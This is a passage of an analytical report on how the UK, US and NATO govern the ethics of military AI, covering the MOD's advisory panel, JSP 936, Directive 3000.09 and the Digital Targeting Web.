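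In its reply to the Lords committee, published in November 2023, the MOD wrote that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. It was exploring whether to publish the Panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes, and perhaps an annual transparency report. By May 2024 it had published the earlier minutes, and it continued to publish minutes routinely. In August 2026 the MOD's web page on the Panel listed terms of reference, membership and minutes, but no transparency report or information on members' interests.

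The published minutes are also a limited check on the MOD. The first meeting's minutes attribute many comments to named people, but the later ones mostly list points made "in conversation", without names. A reader cannot tell whether one of those warnings came from the disarmament campaigner, the arms company's engineer or a general, and can seldom find out what officials did about it.

### Advice without a veto

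Drone Wars UK objected that, because the Panel could only advise, decisions on ethics would rest with "the same people who are responsible for winning battles".

Taddeo made a similar point to the Lords, though she supported the Panel as "a good effort in the right direction". She hoped nobody would think it was enough to ensure ethical behaviour. She warned that if practitioners alone turned the principles into working rules, they might be tempted to reduce the principles to simple measures and overlook the need to balance them against each other. She wanted a second body in which ethics had more leverage, "a panel with a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations". It would also have to meet high standards of transparency and accountability.

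Appointed experts who could veto a military operation would take over part of a decision for which ministers answer to Parliament, without being answerable in the same way. They might also have to decide within minutes, using secret intelligence. A power of review would avoid most of these problems. Reviewers with access to the files could examine a system before the MOD bought it, or an operation after it ended, and publish what they were able to. Ministers would keep the decision but would find it harder to ignore the advice quietly.

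In January 2024 Chris Moore-Bick, whose unit served as the secretariat, told the Panel that MOD officials were studying Taddeo's paper on an ethics board with greater decision-making powers. Such a board could decide how far a system might fall short of an ethical requirement, depending on the risk of its use. Moore-Bick's own options were more modest: a transparency report, a wider range of case studies, and opportunities for members to advise the Defence AI Centre. The members agreed that these would be useful. None of the options would have given the Panel a power of veto or review, and it never acquired one.

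### NATO without an outside panel

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is a forum for member governments, so it cannot serve as an outside check on them. An academic or campaigner who wanted to change NATO's position would have had to persuade a national government first, because the alliance had no standing panel of outside ethicists to advise it.

Each government can check the others by refusing to join a consensus. This protects them from each other's preferences, but it is less useful for a concern that they all have reasons to play down, such as the cost of delaying a weapon for further tests. Some outside expertise may still have reached NATO through member governments. Moore-Bick's unit contributed to the review board's work while also running the Panel, but the Panel's members heard about NATO mainly through short updates from officials.

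### What remained by December 2026

The Panel's future chair was still unconfirmed at its eleventh meeting because the MOD was reorganising. Tim Dafforn, the Chief Scientific Adviser, was standing in for the Director General for Transformation, whose private secretary attended. Under the terms of reference, the chair was responsible for convening the Panel, so without a chair it could lapse even if nobody decided to abolish it.

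The report that an AI Expert Advisory Group had replaced the Panel comes from an autumn 2026 article by Drone Wars UK, which commented, "Experts apparently being preferred to ethics." Reporting in November 2026 that the Panel had not met since December 2025 is consistent with this account. The MOD's web page still described the Panel in the present tense in August, but this is weak evidence that the Panel was active, because the page also named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, which had been out of date since at least the previous December.

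In April 2026 the MOD told Parliament about changes to its advisory bodies in a statement, *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (UK Parliament, 2026). It had closed a committee on the medical effects of less lethal weapons and reclassified two others, which advise on medical compensation and nuclear research. The statement was the most obvious place for an announcement about the Panel, but does not mention it. This proves little, because the statement dealt with formally constituted public bodies and the MOD had always described the Panel as informal. It does show that, because the Panel was informal, the MOD could retire its ethics advisers without the kind of statement it gave Parliament about closing the medical committee.

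The Panel has most likely ended, though the claim that a new group replaced it rests on one sentence in an article by Drone Wars UK, a campaign organisation. Drone Wars UK does not say who sits on or chairs the new group, or whether its remit includes ethics. If the MOD kept some of the same people and continued to publish minutes, little more than the name could have changed. Less encouragingly, Drone Wars UK reports in the same article that the MOD gave £100 million to a taskforce for rapid AI development, which ministers exempted from standard financial and procedural controls. Officials had put a similar problem of speed and assurance to the Panel in May 2024.

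The Defense Innovation Board's legal status made its existence clearer than the UK panel's but gave it little security. An advisory committee's charter normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it, and a defence secretary can also remove members. In early 2021 Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended the department's advisory committees, including the Board, for a review. The Board later resumed under a new chair, Michael Bloomberg. The Pentagon made further changes to its advisory boards in 2025 and 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the Board survived them as a separate body. The principles do not depend on the Board's survival, because the DoD had adopted them as its own.

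The DoD's internal Responsible AI Working Council, a group of officials from across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (described in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). The officials in charge said they had other priorities. Staff from four parts of the department told the auditors they ran into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The council still had no charter when the auditors reported in October 2026.

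## What makes the principles binding

A recommendation is advice the recipient may ignore. A political commitment is a government's public promise, and breaking it damages the government's credibility but carries no legal penalty. A ministry uses an internal order to direct its staff. It can discipline people who disobey, but it can also rewrite or withdraw the order without asking lawmakers. A law binds the ministry as well as its staff, and courts can enforce it.

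| Text | Force | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board's principles (2019) | Recommendation | Nobody |
| DoD principles (2020) and Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal orders | DoD personnel |
| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | Political commitment | Allied governments, by their own promise |
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | Political commitment and departmental policy | The MOD |
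| JSP 936 (2024) | Internal order | MOD staff, and suppliers through their contracts |
| Law of war | Law | States, their armed forces and individual soldiers |

Breaking an AI principle is not a crime in itself, unlike a war crime, for which an officer can go to prison. The principles therefore depend on officials checking each other's work.

### JSP 936 from first idea to withdrawal

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) internal order. It applies to all MOD staff and to every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal. It covers software that recognises targets and language models that help with personnel work, but not search engines, predictive text or low-risk uses of office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice.

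In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that JSP 936 "mandates" that every use of AI address the relevant safety, ethical and legal considerations (Pollard (2025), in *Defence*). But the directive's cover note calls the requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A project can also depart from a requirement it cannot meet, provided staff assess and manage the extra risk.

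A project team starts by taking legal advice and identifying everyone the system could affect, including the people it might help to attack. The team then assesses the ethical risks, and reassesses them whenever a change to the project alters the overall risk. It considers how likely each harm is and how serious it would be, then gives the use of AI one of five ratings, which determines who has to approve that use.

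| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Department-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Teams rate the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and working. This is a sensible way to decide whether a system is fit to use, but it also gives the team some influence over who examines its work. A tool that ranks targets, for example, might be a severe risk without safeguards and a moderate one with them. If the team is too optimistic about the safeguards, the senior officials best placed to question them may never see the project. The MOD gives "special attention" to AI used to apply force and to novel or contentious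 uses, but the wording is unclear about whether teams must always refer these to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit or only when the rating is high.

During development, engineers must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. They must record where the data came from and show that the system behaves safely in conditions outside its intended use. After deployment, staff must monitor its performance. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, they must halt development or use until they can manage the risk. This rule partly makes up for the lack of a shutdown requirement in the British principles, but it does not require engineers to build an off switch into the system or specify who gives the order to halt.

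These rules apply to suppliers through their contracts. MOD teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver AI that is dependable enough for its purpose. A supplier that builds on commercial or open-source software must explain why the finished product still deserves confidence. Other terms are only recommended, including access to the data and algorithms throughout the system's life. Without that access, the MOD could struggle to investigate a fault once the supplier is no longer involved.

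The executive board of each major MOD organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and some independent assurance. These checks all take place inside the MOD. JSP 936 creates no outside inspector and sets no penalty for a breach, though ordinary military or civil service discipline could apply.

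Compliance with JSP 936 can depend heavily on individual staff. The directive requires documents produced with the help of AI to be labelled as such, at least where the use falls within its scope. But the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves staff to verify AI-generated information, according to a freedom of information response reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

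### What the senior officers found

Each of these organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for having processes that address the five principles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations had appointed one, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The officers arrange training, delegate work to specialists and make sure that staff can escalate serious risks. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and JSP 936 gives them no general power to stop a project.

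The 2025 report summarised the officers' first statements and described the MOD's work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. Every officer identified the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Organisations also urgently needed more consistent contract terms, which matter because the contract is what binds a supplier.

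The report is candid about skills but gives little evidence about individual systems. It does not disclose how many projects received each risk rating, how many went to ministers or whether any were halted. It concludes, based on statements from the organisations it assessed, that local management of AI ethics varies but is "appropriate" to the risks. It also urges the MOD to act on "the report's recommendations", although the published version does not list them.

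### Parliament's recommendations and a new framework

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems wanted stronger outside scrutiny. In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, it recommended that the government:

- adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons;
- ensure human control at every stage of such a weapon's life;
- lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control;
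- design its procurement process for AI;
- put Parliament at the centre of decisions about autonomous weapons.

POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, also quotes the committee's view that integrating humans and AI effectively is essential for complying with international law.

The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. A definition would have made it easier for Parliament to tell whether a particular weapon broke the government's promise not to develop fully autonomous ones. The government repeated an existing promise that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons, and relied on its existing policy for human control more generally. JSP 936, published that November, added detailed duties for staff but was still an order that the MOD could change by itself.

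The MOD may now be changing JSP 936. On 10 June 2026 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the department's most senior officials wrote to all staff, promising a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI with detailed action plans from each part of the department. The actions on people and culture in their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), include a promise to "develop MOD's legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". The letter does not mention JSP 936 or the five principles, so this could mean anything from a routine update to a replacement. The MOD was due to review JSP 936 anyway, having undertaken to do so at least every two years.

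Some of the letter could strengthen the checks. The MOD wants to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly, which might ease the shortage of skilled assessors. But most of the letter is about speed, including a request that staff "be bold". Healey has since resigned. Dan Jarvis succeeded him, and Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the MOD has published the promised approach.

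### The American orders and the 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Mark Esper made the US principles an internal order in a February 2020 memorandum. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them in a May 2021 memorandum that set out six areas of work, including governance, training and users' trust in the systems. In June 2022 she approved the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided this work into specific tasks and named the offices responsible for them.

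The firmest check applies only to weapons. The DoD reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, keeping the rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" that The Cove contrasts with the British policy. The senior officials for policy and for either technology or procurement, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They must also confirm that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the five ethical principles. Officials can therefore reject a weapon for breaching the principles. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

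The review does not cover every use of AI in targeting. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program that recommends buildings to an officer, who then orders the strike, falls outside that definition even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. The five principles still apply to such a program, but it does not go through the senior review that enforces them.

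Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the department's priorities. Hegseth rejected what he called utopian ideas of responsible AI and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He ordered officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits. He also created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute.

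The strategy did not cancel the five principles or Directive 3000.09. But the principles are not statutory, and the new board may be able to waive the tests and reviews that put them into practice. Since the 2024 fiscal year, Congress has required the department to notify it of changes to the directive, which makes a quiet repeal harder but not impossible. The "any lawful use" terms also give suppliers no contractual right to forbid a lawful use they consider unethical, which removes a possible outside check.

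The department has also cut its civilian protection offices, according to the UK Defence Journal's account of a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The principles appear to remain official policy but to carry less authority. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argued that the department should adopt "meaningful human control", a standard that neither the principles nor the directive contains.

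### Why NATO cannot compel its members

In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that companies and public institutions could use to check that their AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO expected to complete it by the end of 2023, but in November 2024 the Ministry of Defence wrote that the board was still developing it. It is unconfirmed whether the board has since finished it.

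A finished standard would give testers in different countries a common set of questions, but it would bind national forces only if their governments adopted it. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept the six principles, gave more attention to generative AI and called for an alliance-wide system for testing AI. The revision did not give NATO the power to inspect a member's weapons or stop a national project.

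NATO would need its member governments' consent to enforce its AI principles against them. Those governments buy their own weapons and keep ultimate authority over their own forces. NATO's founding treaty creates no court to judge breaches of a policy like this and no procedure for expelling a member. A government that ignored the principles would face, at most, criticism from its allies or an ally's refusal to use its AI.

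JSP 936 lets British officials refuse AI or data from another country. Before the MOD uses either, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, or someone acting for them, must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with a partner, because the officer "should", rather than "must", be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy.

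### The Digital Targeting Web

The MOD's Digital Targeting Web is a demanding test of the British rules. It will link sensors, the people who decide on targets, and weapons across the armed forces. POST gives the example of a radar that detects a suspected enemy tank. The network shows a commander that a drone is close enough to confirm the sighting, then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. In 2025 the government announced £1 billion for the network and committed to a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* reports that by November 2026 the network had strong foundations but still had gaps in implementation. Its recommendations include fixing shortages of digital skills in the organisations that design, assure and operate the network.

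One of the project team's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill objected in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* that safeguards take time because they add steps, even when software carries out some of them. Their objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to military technology, since four defence and technology companies supported the project. The principle is easier to defend if it means doing legal work in advance, such as agreeing lists of protected sites before a war. But those lists cannot show whether a building has changed hands since they were agreed.

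According to the UK Defence Journal, some practitioners told the RUSI researchers that rigorous safeguards were an unacceptable risk against enemies who ignored them. The researchers also expected that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to authorise most strikes. One European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one about every 29 seconds. Even with many officers sharing the work, each check would have to be short to prevent a backlog.

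JSP 936 applies to this kind of decision support, and a component rated severe would go to the Second Permanent Secretary or a minister, who would approve the use of the system but not each strike. A network is harder to rate than a single product, because software that identifies vehicles and software that chooses weapons might each carry a moderate risk, but an error in one could pass into the other. JSP 936 requires teams to consider such cascading failures, so the MOD could insist on a rating for the whole chain as well as for its parts.

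The difference between "must" and "should" matters for the tool in the earlier example, which ranks a clinic as a militia headquarters because its record is out of date. Engineers must record where the data came from and monitor the system's performance. But two of the most useful protections for the officer are only recommendations: identifying other sources of information when AI gives advice, and having an expert check its output before a risky decision. The MOD could make both compulsory for targeting by changing "should" to "must". It could also set a maximum age for records and require staff to report how often officers reject the system's suggestions. A very low rejection rate would be a reason to investigate whether people were approving targets without thinking, though it would not prove that they were.

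The MOD generally answers concerns about AI targeting by saying that humans will keep meaningful control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK called the MOD's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". JSP 936 addresses part of this criticism because it requires teams to specify where people are involved and who is accountable in every agreed context of use. However, the public cannot see those specifications, and ministers can change the policy. Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that around June 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify removing humans from targeting decisions, though the government still said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

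Two new partnerships will test the British rules on foreign AI and data. In August 2026 the UK gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the UK applies its policies. JSP 936 already makes many tests compulsory, so the proposal would add most if Parliament wrote the tests into law or the MOD had to publish the results that security allowed. A law would prevent ministers from waiving the tests for an urgent project.
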